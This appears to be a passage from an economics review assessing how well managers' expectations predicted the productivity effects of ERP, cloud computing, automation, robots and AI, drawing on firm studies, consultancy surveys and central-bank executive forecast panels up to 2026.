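Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) used 186 announcements by firms installing ERP to study the firms' later performance. They found some evidence of higher profitability, but no improvement in long-term stock returns. ERP could still have benefited shareholders, because investors who expected a gain may have already raised the share price. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2007) counted the study's announcements of ERP and related systems together and found that 98% fell between 1995 and 1999, a period of rapid growth and rising share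 prices.

### Purchase and go-live

As with computers, firms that buy ERP may report better results only because successful firms have more money to spend on software. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, tested this using the delay between buying a system and using it. One company they studied decided to buy an ERP system in 1992, paid for it in December 1994, began installing it in July 1995 and had all of it running in January 1997.

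Buying an ERP system shows that managers expect a benefit, but the system cannot make a firm more productive until people use it. If successful firms simply buy more ERP, they should already be ahead of other firms when they buy. If the system itself raises productivity, the improvement should appear only after go-live, the date a firm starts to use it.

Aral and colleagues had purchase and go-live dates for all American customers of one large ERP vendor between 1998 and 2005, and matched 623 of them to company accounts. They used the same kind of equation as Hitt and colleagues. The table shows the estimated differences, again as logarithms multiplied by 100, with standard errors in brackets.

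| Measure | At purchase | After go-live |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +0.9 (4.5) | +7.1 (3.0) |
| Cost of goods sold relative to stock held | +4.0 (5.6) | +15.2 (3.9) |
| Sales relative to assets | +4.9 (4.1) | +16.6 (2.7) |
| Profit relative to assets | −0.4 (6.8) | −4.4 (4.6) |
| Profit relative to sales | +0.5 (6.8) | −7.0 (4.7) |

Firms that had bought a system but weren't using it looked much like other customers. Firms that were using one had about 7% higher sales per employee and needed less stock for the same business. Sales per employee and the other operating ratios did not predict which firms would buy ERP. Aral and colleagues concluded that using ERP causes better performance. They found the same pattern in their 2007 draft, which covers 698 firms.

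The test is clever, but its result is less certain than that conclusion suggests. The estimate at purchase is so imprecise that the true figure could easily be 7 as well. The two estimates for sales per employee differ by 6.2 points. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 5.4, so chance could account for it. The results for stock and for sales relative to assets are stronger.

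Aral and colleagues mention that some of the vendor's customers bought an ERP system but never went live. The firms that did go live may have been better run, and good management would raise their sales per employee with or without the software. Separating purchase from use removes the bias from rich firms buying more technology, but not the bias from capable firms being more likely to finish installing it. The bias from purchasing may be fairly small for IT in general. *The Productivity of Information Technology Investments* finds that correcting for how firms choose their IT spending lowers the estimated returns by only about 10%.

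The gain also depends on the measure. When Aral and colleagues allowed for each firm's labour, capital and materials, the estimated effect of ERP on output was −0.2%, with a standard error of 1.8. So the average firm sold more per employee, but its total factor productivity, or output relative to all its inputs, did not rise. The estimated effects on profit were negative but not statistically significant. On average, managers would therefore have been right to forecast higher sales per employee, but not higher total factor productivity or profit.

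### Firms that went on to buy more

The vendor also sold systems for managing suppliers and customer relationships. Every firm that installed these systems already had ERP. Aral and colleagues compared these firms with those that installed only ERP.

| Group | Output, allowing for labour, capital and materials |
|---|---|
| ERP only | −4.9% |
| ERP and the supplier system | +8.0% |
| ERP and both other systems | +11.3% |

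The average effect near zero therefore combines a loss of about 5% in one group with gains of 8% or more in the others. Aral and colleagues call this a virtuous cycle, in which firms that benefit from ERP spend the proceeds on more software and benefit again. The purchase test gives a different result for the later systems than for ERP. Firms that bought the supplier system already had about 15% higher sales per employee when they bought it, and high sales per employee predicted which firms would buy it.

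A simpler explanation is that stronger firms were more likely to buy the later systems. A firm whose ERP project went badly is unlikely to buy more from the same vendor, so the firms that stopped at ERP include most of the failures. The data can't show whether ERP made the strong firms strong. Either way, the decision to buy a second system appears to be a better indicator of a firm's prospects than the decision to buy the first. By then managers had seen how their own company coped with new software, while first-time buyers had to rely mostly on sellers, consultants and other firms' experience.

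### How well expectations predicted the gains from ERP

Managers were partly right about the direction of the effects. After their ERP systems went live, firms had higher sales per employee and less inventory relative to sales, which is broadly what ERP was supposed to achieve. The evidence on profit is mixed, since Hendricks and colleagues found some improvement and Aral and colleagues found none. The evidence for higher total factor productivity is weak.

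Managers overestimated the gains from ERP, if their own later judgments are a fair guide. Employee productivity fell short of expectations in the survey by Jones and colleagues, and most of Panorama's respondents said they got half or less of what they anticipated. Both surveys compare expected gains with perceived gains. Nobody seems to have compared managers' percentage forecasts for ERP with the gains in the same firms' accounts, so it isn't possible to fit a calibration line or work out a correction factor. Fewer than one in ten of the companies in Schubert and Williams's cases calculated a return, so most had no such forecast.

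For the same reason, there is no direct evidence on ranking. Firms that stopped at ERP did differ greatly from firms that went further, so there were differences to rank. Buying an ERP system was a poor predictor of which group a firm would join, because all firms in both groups had bought one.

A survey that asked only about the next few years would have been most misleading about timing. In a typical project, benefits started 31 months after the project began, so a question about the next three years would have covered only five months of them. Firms might also have been in the dip after go-live for some of that time. Delay does not explain the whole shortfall, however, because the managers whom Jones and colleagues surveyed had been using their systems for three to seven years and still reported less benefit than they had expected.

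## Cloud computing, robots and software automation, 2010s to early 2020s

Firms that bought ERP systems around 2000 usually ran them on their own servers. Cloud computing lets a firm rent storage, processing power and software over the internet and pay for what it uses. Amazon began selling such services in 2006, when a virtual computer cost about $0.10 an hour, and its average prices roughly halved between 2009 and 2016, according to *Let's Switch to the Cloud* (Duso and Schiersch, 2022). The share of EU firms using the cloud rose from 18% in 2014 to 41% in 2021.

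Renting computers can raise a firm's sales per employee, as hiring a contractor can, because the provider's staff take over work that the firm's own IT staff used to do. Value added is a better measure of whether the firm has gained because it subtracts the provider's bill.

### Accenture's surveys of cloud outcomes

The consultancy Accenture surveyed large companies about the cloud in 2018, 2020 and 2022. It asked how fully they had achieved the outcomes they expected in cost, speed, service levels and "business enablement" (innovation and the use of data). From 2020 it also asked about resilience. The figures below are averages across these outcomes.

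| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 200 senior IT professionals | Business and IT executives at 750 companies | 800 business and IT leaders |
| Fully achieved | 35% | 37% | 42% |
| Fully or mostly achieved | 78% | 83% | about 90% |

Accenture publicised the first of these results as a failure in a press release titled *Cloud Migration Journeys Have Not Achieved Expected Benefits for Two-Thirds of Enterprises* (2019), which also mentioned that more than 90% of respondents were satisfied. After the second survey, Accenture wrote in *Modern Cloud Champions* that 63% of companies were failing to get the value they expected. But *Sky high hopes* (2020), also from Accenture, reported that most of that 63% had "mostly" achieved what they expected, and that only 17% of all respondents had done worse.

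The answer options also didn't let companies report getting more than they expected. If forecasts were right on average and equally likely to be too high or too low, about half of the companies would fall short on any one outcome, so the "fully achieved" share might be only about 50%. The surveys suggest that companies expected somewhat too much, but a score of 37% is much less alarming compared with 50% than with 100%.

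The rise from 37% to 42%, which Accenture's *The race to cloud* presents as progress, can be explained by the larger share of heavy cloud users among respondents. The share who ran at least three quarters of their computing work in the cloud rose from 11% in 2020 to 62% in 2022. Among these heavy users, the share reporting full achievement went from 46% to 47%. It stayed at 36% among moderate users and fell from 28% to 21% among light users. If heavy users had stayed at 46% in 2022 and everyone else had matched the moderate users, the total would still have been 42%. Firms may do better as they use the cloud more, or firms that are pleased with it may use it more. Accenture didn't report following the same companies, so the figures cannot separate these two explanations.

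Accenture (2020) reported that only 29% of respondents were completely confident that their cloud projects would deliver the expected value on time. Answers to two questions about the cloud's benefits also varied with job title, so the results depended on which executives were asked. According to *Sky high hopes*, 49% of chief executives thought the cloud could greatly help reduce business risk, compared with 34% of chief operating officers. For meeting sustainability goals, the shares were 66% and 28%.

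Accenture sells cloud migration and runs cloud systems for clients. It had 70,000 cloud staff in 2020 and planned to invest $3 billion in the business over three years. It therefore benefits if companies believe the cloud is valuable and that they need help to get that value. *Sky high hopes* recommended outside managed services, which Accenture provides, partly because 48% of companies that used them heavily had fully achieved their expected benefits, against 35% of other companies. But heavy cloud users were about ten times as likely as light users to rely on such services, so the services may explain little of the gap.

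An independent survey of 114 British firms by Opara-Martins and colleagues, summarised by Duso and Schiersch, had similar results on costs. About 40% of the firms had adopted the cloud partly to save money, and 46% because they could add or drop capacity easily. When asked what they had gained, 70% named capacity and scalability. Fewer named cost savings, and those that did were larger firms. Lower cost was also the outcome that Accenture's respondents were least likely to have fully achieved in 2022. Neither survey measured how large a saving firms expected, so the results do not show how far off the forecasts were.

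### British firms and the spread of fibre broadband

The cloud's effect on firms is hard to measure because firms choose whether to use it. In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis used official British data on 8,251 firms for 2008, 2013 and 2015. They looked for an instrument, meaning something that affected whether a firm used the cloud but had no other connection with its performance.

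The researchers used fibre broadband as an instrument for cloud use. Between 2009 and 2014, telephone exchanges in Britain gained fibre connections at different times, and the speed a firm could get depended on its distance from the exchange. A connection 200 metres from the street cabinet ran at about 80 megabits a second, and one 2,000 metres away at about 17. Some exchange sites were chosen in the nineteenth century, so firms had not picked their addresses with fibre in mind. The researchers excluded firms founded after 2008 and firms that moved. A fibre connection at the local exchange raised a firm's probability of using the cloud by about 10 percentage points, minus about 3 points for each kilometre of distance.

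The researchers then compared changes in performance between firms that fibre had made more and less likely to use the cloud. If fibre leads 10 firms in 100 to adopt the cloud, and average sales per employee across the 100 rise by 6%, the method attributes the whole rise to those 10 firms, a gain of about 60% each. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption about fibre's other effects. If fibre also raised average sales per employee by 1% in some other way, such as through faster communication with customers, that would add about 10 percentage points to the estimated effect of the cloud.

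DeStefano and colleagues tested whether fibre was a valid instrument in several ways. Firms in areas that later got fibre had not been growing faster beforehand. Fibre did not predict the use of other technologies, such as ERP or online selling. After fibre arrived, employment grew at firms within a kilometre of the exchange, where fibre was much faster than the old connections, but not at firms further away. These checks make the instrument more credible, though they can't rule out every other effect of a better connection.

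The estimated effects over seven years are again differences in logarithms multiplied by 100, but they are so large that they are no longer close to percentages. For example, 83 means a rise of about 130%. "Young" firms were at most ten years old in 2008.

| Effect of using the cloud | Young firms | Older firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 103 | 35 | 44 |
| Employment | 94 | 13 | 33 |
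| Sales minus employment | 9 | 21 | 12 |
| Sales per employee, as reported | 83 | 64 | 65 |

The clearest result is that using the cloud raised young firms' employment by about 14% a year and their sales by about 16% a year. The same estimates for older firms are not statistically significant.

The productivity result is much less reliable. Sales per employee is sales divided by employment, so the last two rows should agree if the researchers used the same firms and records for all three outcomes. But the reported estimate for young firms is a 130% rise in sales per employee, whereas the sales and employment estimates imply about 10%. According to Duso and Schiersch, a 2020 version of the paper found no statistically significant effect on productivity in either age group. The researchers also could not calculate TFP, because they lacked full data on capital. The study gives good support to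 a forecast that the cloud would help a young firm grow, but not to a forecast of a particular rise in sales per employee.

### American plants and German firms

Jin and McElheran (2025), in *Economies Before Scale*, could measure productivity more fully because they used confidential US Census Bureau records on more than 26,000 manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. The records covered each plant's labour, materials, energy and capital, as well as the computers it owned. Cloud spending was not listed separately, so the researchers measured all the IT services a plant bought from outside, including data storage, processing and advice.

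Among plants up to five years old, spending 1% more on IT services was associated with 0.007% higher sales, holding other inputs constant. Older plants showed no effect on average. The young plants spent an average of about $20,000 a year on IT services and had average sales of $30 million, so 1% more spending is $200 and 0.007% more sales is $2,100. An extra dollar of spending was therefore associated with about ten dollars of output. This is a rough estimate, based on averages that a few big plants pull upwards. The high return probably also reflects other things that plants buying these services did well, as with the high returns that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for computers.

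Jin and McElheran tried several ways to account for the fact that firms choose their own spending. They found that spending came before productivity gains. Most of their statistical corrections gave estimates between 0.007 and 0.031. Another, which used the share of local businesses that provided data services as an instrument, gave 0.402. That is more than fifty times the basic estimate and hard to believe as an average effect.

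The timing is the best evidence that the cloud was involved in these gains. Young plants had no measurable gains from outside IT services until after 2009, when cloud services suited to businesses became widely available, while their gains from computers they owned did not change. Young plants that bought more IT services were also somewhat less likely to close, while those that owned more computers were more likely to close. The researchers think renting helps most when a business doesn't yet know how much computing it will need. In industries with unpredictable demand, even older plants gained from renting.

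Duso and Schiersch studied 2,937 German firms in 2014 and 2016. They also used broadband as an instrument for cloud use, measured by the availability of a 16-megabit connection in each municipality. They accounted for each firm's capital and measured output by value added instead of sales. Cloud use raised labour productivity in manufacturing and in information and communication services, but broadband availability influenced cloud use only in manufacturing, so the evidence for services is weaker. Only 281 firms appeared in both years, so the researchers could not follow firms over time.

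In the published version of Duso and Schiersch (2025), the gains went to large firms, particularly in manufacturing, and small firms gained nothing. This conflicts with the common belief that the cloud helps small firms most, and with DeStefano and colleagues' finding that the effects were strongest at small, young firms. DeStefano and colleagues also found that British firms that adopted the cloud cut their IT investment per employee by 42%, while Duso and Schiersch found no such cut among German firms.

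Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured productivity. Unlike sales per employee, value added subtracts what a firm spends on cloud services. Duso and Schiersch also report that Gal and colleagues, comparing firms in several countries, found a modest effect of the cloud that was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for investment in equipment and software. By contrast, *Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* (2025) links cloud adoption, inferred from firms' hiring, to significant productivity gains among large American companies. The evidence supports a positive effect in some groups of firms, but the studies don't agree on which groups.

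Firms also took time to learn to use the cloud well. Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, examined more than a billion virtual machines rented by nearly 100,000 firms and measured how much of the computing power the firms used. New users became 33% more efficient in their first year, but their efficiency took four years to level off. An executive who judged the cloud after two years would therefore have done so while the firm was still learning to use it. The study measured the efficiency of computing, not of the whole firm.

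### Software robots and digital transformations

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that operates other programs as an office worker would, for example by copying figures from an emailed invoice into an accounts system. Deloitte, a consultancy that helps companies install RPA, surveyed users in *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017). They reported recovering their costs in less than a year, and 59% said that RPA had met or exceeded their expectations for cost reduction, while 86% said the same for productivity. But only 3% of the organisations had reached 50 or more software robots, so most were judging small projects.

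In *Automation with intelligence* (2019), Deloitte reported that executives expected automation to cut costs by 22% over the next three years, and that organisations already using it at scale had cut costs by 27%. The two figures describe different organisations, and those that reached scale are the ones whose early projects worked, so the comparison doesn't show that the executives' forecast was too cautious. The effect on total costs also depends on which costs fell. If a firm automates tasks that make up 4% of its costs and saves 27% on them, its total costs fall by about 1%.

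McKinsey found a much larger shortfall for digital transformations, which are company-wide programmes to rebuild operations around software and data. In *Three new mandates for capturing a digital transformation's full value* (2022), respondents reported capturing, on average, 31% of the revenue increase and 25% of the cost savings they had expected. McKinsey sells advice on such programmes, so it benefits when executives worry that theirs are falling short.

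These are among the few figures that measure the gap between expectation and result, but executives supplied both, often from memory. The low savings also contrast with Bower's older study of capital projects, in which cost-cutting projects beat their forecasts and new products fell far short. A likely reason is that a new machine replaces a known cost, while a digital programme saves money only if the firm also shuts down old systems and changes people's jobs. Accenture similarly blamed disappointing cloud savings on costs arriving before the savings did.

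### Industrial robots

For industrial robots, firms' accounts provide better evidence than executives' expectations. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka used an annual survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 that recorded whether each firm used robots. Firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive, so the researchers compared them with non-adopters that had looked similar beforehand. Adopters' output rose by 20% to 25% within four years and their employment by about 10%, which implies that output per worker rose by roughly 9% to 14%. Labour's share of costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

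Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found a similar pattern in France in *Competing with Robots* (2020). Only 598 of the 55,390 manufacturers they studied adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these were large firms that employed about a fifth of the sector's workers. Their value added grew by about 20% more than that of other firms, and their productivity and employment also grew. Some of the growth came at the expense of competitors, which lost sales and cut jobs, and robots reduced employment in the industry as a whole.

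Firms choose whether to adopt a technology, and matching them on their past does not fully correct for this in either study. A manufacturer that has just won a large order may buy robots to fill it, and its output would have risen without them. The comparison is also misleading because the robots made the comparison firms do worse, as the French result on competitors shows.

The US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey came closest to recording firms' motives and results together. It asked more than 300,000 firms about robots, AI, specialised software, cloud computing and other automated equipment. *Automation and the Workforce* (2022), by a team that included Acemoglu and Restrepo, reports that firms gave various reasons for adopting these technologies, including automating tasks that workers had done. Adopters said their need for skilled workers had increased but reported little clear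 change in employment. The researchers calculated separately, from the firms' records, that firms using the technologies had 11.4% higher labour productivity. This figure compares users with non-users and does not estimate how much the technology added. The survey did not ask firms how large a gain they expected.

### Why shortfalls and gains appear together

Suppose ten firms each expect a new technology to raise productivity by 20%. Two of them get the full 20%, three get 8% and five get nothing. A consultancy that surveys them would report that 80% of firms missed their targets and that firms captured only 32% of the expected gain. An economist who compares them with similar firms that did not adopt the technology would find an average gain of 6.4%. Both would be right, and a 6.4% gain could still be worthwhile.

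The 20% target may be high because managers inflated it to win approval, or because firms tend to choose projects whose gains they have overestimated (the optimizer's curse). Jaikumar also found uneven results in the 1980s, when similar factory machines performed very differently under different managers. As with the uneven returns on computers, the average of 6.4% would be the wrong forecast for each of the ten firms.

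The surveys and the measured studies also covered different firms. Accenture's 2020 and 2022 respondents all came from companies with revenue above $1 billion, while the young British firms that grew with the cloud had fewer than 20 employees on average. Large companies also had to move old systems, which Accenture's respondents listed among their main obstacles. The gains may therefore really have been smaller at the firms that reported disappointment in the surveys.

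A company can also achieve everything it expected without becoming more productive. Some of Accenture's outcomes, such as resilience, protect a firm against breakdowns and may never raise sales per employee. Competition matters more for economy-wide forecasts. Even if the French robot adopters had correctly forecast their own growth, adding up their forecasts would have overstated the gain to French industry, because they took some of their sales from rivals.

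## Executive forecast panels and their record, 2000s to 2026

McKinsey's respondents had to recall what they had expected from their digital transformations. A panel avoids this problem because researchers record each forecast when they receive it. Central banks and universities run several such panels, mainly to track sales, prices and hiring. The two main 2026 papers on AI took most of their survey answers from these panels, and both use the panels' record on ordinary forecasts as a reason to trust executives' expectations about AI.

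### How the panels work

| Panel | Who runs it | Start | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CFO Survey, United States | Duke University and, since 2020, the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta | 1996 | About 1,330 finance executives answered at least once in 2024–25 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, United States | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | 2014 | About 1,000 answers a month |
| Decision Maker Panel, United Kingdom | Bank of England | 2016 | About 2,500 answers a month |
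| Bundesbank Online Panel – Firms, Germany | Deutsche Bundesbank | 2020 | 8,000 to 9,000 answers a quarter |

The Australian panel in the four-country AI survey began only in 2024, so it has almost no record to check.

Recruiters for the Atlanta and Bank of England panels telephone each executive to confirm their job and company before letting them join. The Bundesbank draws its firms from the official business register and surveys each one once a quarter. Members of the American and British panels are not paid, which Yotzov and colleagues count as a strength. Paid online surveys of executives attract impostors, and Yotzov and colleagues cite one study in which impostors made up as much as 80% of the sample.

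Managers also have less reason to exaggerate in these panels than in business cases. Answers to the Atlanta survey are confidential and go to a Federal Reserve Bank, so managers gain nothing obvious by giving a high figure. Panel forecasts should therefore contain little deliberate overstatement, though they can still be mistaken.

The Atlanta survey also records how sure executives are. Each gives five possible figures for the firm's sales growth over the next year, from lowest to highest, and a probability for each figure. An executive might answer as follows.

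| Scenario | Sales growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −8% | 10% |
| Low | 0% | 20% |
| Middle | 4% | 40% |
| High | 8% | 20% |
| Highest | 16% | 10% |

The executive's forecast is the probability-weighted average of the five figures, 4%. The weighted average distance from that forecast is 0.1 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4 points, so this executive expects to miss by about 4 points. The four-country survey's AI questions offered five fixed answers instead, so executives could not say how uncertain they were.

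### Average forecasts and average results

Executives' forecasts for the next year or less are nearly right on average. Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, used 1,133 forecasts that finance executives at large American companies gave the CFO Survey between 2005 and 2012. The executives expected their companies' earnings to grow by 7% on average, and earnings grew by 9%. Wall Street analysts, forecasting for a wider group of companies in the same years, expected 16%, and those companies' earnings also grew by 9%.

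Barrero (2019), in *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, found that managers in the Atlanta survey forecast sales slightly below the actual results on average, and that only those at the smallest firms seemed too pessimistic. Managers have a worse record with IT projects, where they often admit to overstating the benefits.

British firms' sales forecasts were accurate on average for the current year but too low over two years. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2021) used a survey that the Office for National Statistics sent to about 25,000 firms in July 2017, of which 39% replied. With half the year already over, the median firm expected its sales to grow by 4.6% in 2017, and the median result was 4.7%. For the two years from 2016 to 2018, the median forecast was again 4.6%, but sales grew by 9%.

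The same firms expected the British economy to grow by 0.1% in 2018, but it grew by 1.4%. Professional forecasters came much closer. The survey went out a year after Britain voted to leave the European Union, and many executives seem to have been too gloomy at the same time.

Averaging forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions but does not correct a mistake that most firms share. Executives could easily share a mistake about AI because they read the same news and hear from the same suppliers.

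### Errors at individual firms

Executives' forecasts for their own firms are often far off. In the British survey, the median error, ignoring direction, was 6 percentage points for 2017 sales growth and 11 for two-year growth. In the Atlanta survey, Barrero calculated that managers' own scenarios implied an average error of about 4 points, but the actual average was close to 18.

Researchers call this overconfidence, which differs from optimism because a manager can be right on average and still be much too sure of each forecast. Some of the 18 points may come from errors in the sales figures that executives report, although Yotzov and colleagues found that the British panel's sales and employment figures closely matched company accounts.

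The ranges are still informative. Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2022) found that executives' growth forecasts in the Atlanta survey were highly predictive of actual growth, and that less certain executives made larger errors. This is consistent with Barrero's result, because managers can underestimate their errors and still be right about which forecasts are riskier. For example, a manager who expects to miss by 2 points may miss by 9, while one who expects to miss by 6 may miss by 27.

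Executives have a worse record on the stock market. According to Barrero, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey showed in 2013 that American finance executives underestimated how much returns on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, vary. Other work, summarised by Gennaioli and colleagues, found that the average return these executives expected tended to be higher after the market had risen and did not predict the return over the following year. Professional investors also struggle to forecast share prices, so poor forecasts of them are not very surprising. Barrero's finding is more worrying because it concerns the executives' own firms.

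Managers also expect current conditions to last longer than they do. Barrero found that managers overestimated the coming year's sales growth by another 0.2 points for each extra point of growth at the time of the forecast. On average, a firm growing by 15% would overestimate by 2 points more than a firm growing by 5%.

Gennaioli and colleagues found the same pattern in earnings forecasts. The slope of the line relating forecasts to results was significantly below 1. Random noise in the survey answers could lower the slope by itself, so they tested whether information available when executives made the forecasts predicted the errors. It did, which would not happen if the errors were random noise. Executives were too optimistic after profitable years and too pessimistic after poor ones. At a given firm, each extra percentage point of past earnings relative to assets was associated with a result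 about 5 points lower relative to the forecast.

The same cause probably explains part of the slope of about 0.5 that Yotzov and colleagues found for sales forecasts. If so, correcting only for random error would be incomplete, because the size of the error depends on how well the firm was doing when the executive answered.

Executives act on these forecasts. Across the CFO Survey as a whole, a one-point rise in expected earnings growth went with a 0.6-point rise in planned investment growth. Using a model of how firms hire, Barrero estimated that overconfidence and the habit of projecting current conditions cost a typical firm 2.1% of its value, because managers who think a good year will last hire too many people and then have to cut back. The forecasts therefore seem to be what executives believe, which counts in favour of the panels even where the beliefs are wrong.

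Bloom and colleagues scored 7,756 British firms on how carefully they monitored their work, set targets and rewarded performance. Firms with higher scores made more accurate forecasts of their own sales, even after the researchers allowed for size, age, industry and other differences.

Well-run firms might predict their sales better only because those sales are steadier. The survey's GDP question helps to rule this out, because every firm was forecasting the same number and better-managed firms were still closer. They also gave narrower ranges, so they seem to have known that their forecasts were better. Neither of the two AI papers gives more weight to firms that are better managed or have forecast well in the past, although the panels hold the records needed to weight firms by past accuracy.

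### The checks in the 2026 AI papers

Yotzov and colleagues first compared ten years of sales and employment growth reported by the American and British panels with national statistics. They adjusted the panel figures to have the same average and variability as the official ones, and concluded from the close match on their charts that the panels are accurate and representative. But after that adjustment, the charts can show only that the two rise and fall together, and would look the same even if the panel's firms had grown twice as fast as the economy.

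Their second check compared firms' forecasts with their results a year later and gave the slope of about 0.5. The charts group firms with similar forecasts and plot each group's average result. Suppose a chart divides 36,000 forecasts into 20 groups of 1,800. If single firms miss by 18 points on average and their errors are independent, the group averages will typically be within about half a point of where they would be without those errors. The points will form a neat line even though individual firms' results are widely scattered, so the slope is a better guide than the neatness of the chart.

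Baslandze and colleagues grouped their data further, averaging across firms in each of 14 sectors for each year from 2022 to 2025. They plotted forecasts from the CFO Survey against results for sales, prices, wages and unit costs, with 56 points on each chart. The March version of the paper describes this as "within-firm forecast accuracy", but sector averages can't show how accurate individual firms' forecasts were. An example with four invented firms in one sector shows why.

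| Firm | Forecast growth (%) | Actual growth (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 10 too low |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 too low |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 too high |
| D | 8 | −2 | 10 too high |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The sector's data point would show a perfect forecast even though every firm's forecast was wrong, by 7 points on average, and the firms that expected the most growth had the least.

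The choice of years may also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Inflation was high in 2022 and then fell, so prices, wages and costs rose quickly in most sectors at first and more slowly later. Executives who had only noticed the inflation would still produce an upward slope in the charts. The chart notes also suggest that the researchers averaged the forecasts collected during each calendar year, in which case some executives were forecasting a year that was mostly over.

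Sector averages are still a reasonable test of forecasts for the whole economy. Baslandze and colleagues also compared the panel's sales forecasts with national sales. The forecasts missed the strong recovery of 2021 but were reasonably accurate from 2022 to 2025.

In support of the panel, they also cite Gennaioli and colleagues as showing that finance executives' forecasts of earnings and investment closely track the results. The study supports this for investment, where companies largely carried out their plans, but less so for earnings, where executives' errors were large and predictable.

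The checks do not cover everyone who answered the AI questions. Of the 734 respondents, 602 were panel members, about 45% of those who had answered a survey in the previous two years. The other 132 came from a professional association, Nasdaq companies and Duke's alumni.

### From sales forecasts to the effect of AI

Executives have the most control over prices, wages and investment, so their forecasts of these partly reflect what they plan to do. Sales also depend on customers and competitors, but executives can start from last year's figure and the orders already placed, and a year later they can learn from their error. They can do neither when forecasting the effect of AI, because company accounts don't record it.

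A sales forecast can also be correct even when the forecaster is wrong about AI. Suppose a finance director expects sales to grow by 5%, with 3 points from a growing market and 2 points from AI. If sales grow by 5% but all the growth comes from the market, the panel would record no forecast error, even though AI added nothing.

The effect that executives expect from AI is much smaller than their usual forecasting errors. The four-country survey's average of 1.4% over three years is about half a point a year, and managers' forecasts of sales growth in the Atlanta survey were typically off by nearly forty times that. The AI figure could still be right, because a director might understand one project well without being able to predict a recession or the loss of a big customer. But roughly accurate sales forecasts are not evidence that a director can detect an effect of half a point.

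The forecast periods also differ. The 2026 papers check forecasts covering about one year, while executives in the four-country survey forecast three years ahead. The British firms' median error nearly doubled between their forecasts for 2017 and those for the two years to 2018, and their average forecast became badly wrong.

It is also unclear whether the biases found in sales forecasts carry over to forecasts of AI's productivity gains. Managers usually overestimate how much current conditions will persist. In the four-country survey, however, 89% of executives said that AI had not raised productivity so far, while 37% expected a gain over the next three years. At least a quarter therefore expected a gain without having seen one. Their forecasts must be based mainly on something other than their firm's past results, such as trials, suppliers' claims or the speed at which AI is improving.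 General optimism may also contribute. In the British panel, firms that expected to add more staff also expected larger productivity gains from AI, though growing firms may be better placed to use it.

### Brexit, Covid and forecasts of a single event

A closer test would compare executives' forecasts of how an event would affect their own firms with later estimates of its effect. Researchers could do this for Britain's departure from the European Union, the Covid pandemic and the move to working from home, because the American and British panels were running during all three.

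The British forecasts of 2017 and the American ones for 2021 are weaker evidence, because executives were forecasting their companies' total sales. Both sets were too low, which suggests that executives can be wrong in the same direction in unfamiliar situations, and that the direction may depend on the mood of the time.

To measure the effect of an event, researchers need to compare firms. For Brexit, they could compare firms that sold a lot to the European Union with firms that sold only in Britain. Suppose the exporters expected Brexit to cut their sales by 6% and the other firms expected a cut of 1%, a difference of 5 points. If Brexit actually cut the exporters' sales by 3 points more than the other firms' sales, the forecasts overstated the difference by 2 points.

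This method would miss any effect that Brexit had on both groups, such as a weaker economy. Large events that affect every firm at once are therefore the hardest to use as a test. AI has spread more unevenly, which makes comparison easier, but firms chose whether to adopt it, whereas British exporters had no such choice about Brexit.

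## What executives have said about AI and productivity, 2023 to 2026

Government statisticians first asked firms whether they used AI, not what they gained from it. Yotzov and colleagues cite official surveys in which 9% of British firms used AI in 2023 and 5% of American businesses did in February 2024. The Bank of England began asking its panel about AI in February 2025. By the following winter, Yotzov and colleagues had surveyed executives in four countries, and Baslandze and colleagues had surveyed finance executives in the United States. Both groups asked about the gains so far and the gains executives expected.

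### The four-country survey

On average, executives in the survey reported a gain in sales per employee of 0.29% over the past three years and expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three, but answers were quite different across the four countries.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on productivity so far | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
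| Expected gain over three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The researchers weighted the American, British and German answers by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts as much as 100 firms with ten each. The 89% is therefore closer to a share of workers than to a share of firms. It also includes firms that don't use AI. If all of those firms reported no effect, about 84% of the firms that do use AI saw no effect.

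American, British and German executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by between 0.24% and 0.29% over the previous three years. Australian executives put the gain at 0.49%, although fewer of their firms used AI. The Australian answers are unweighted, which gives small firms more influence and may explain part of the difference. Executives in different countries disagreed much more about how far the gain would grow. American executives expected a gain over the next three years about eight or nine times as large as the previous one, while Australian executives expected one less than twice as large.

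The overall average of 1.4% depends on how many executives answered in each country. Germany supplied the most answers, about 2,500, and its executives were among the least hopeful. Weighting each country by its workforce would have raised the average to about 1.9%, because about three in five workers in the four countries are American.

### Fewer workers or more output?

More than 90% of executives said that AI had not changed how many people their firm employed. Over the next three years, they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% on average, with larger cuts in Britain (1.4%) and the United States (1.2%). Yotzov and colleagues combined this 0.7% fall with a 1.4% gain in productivity (sales per employee) and calculated that AI would raise output by about 0.8%. The two changes add up to 0.7%, and the difference is presumably due to rounding.

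The same sum is revealing for Britain, where the Bank of England had asked the questions earlier in 2025.

| British executives' expectations for the next three years | February to April 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.5% | +1.9% |
| Employment | −0.8% | −1.4% |
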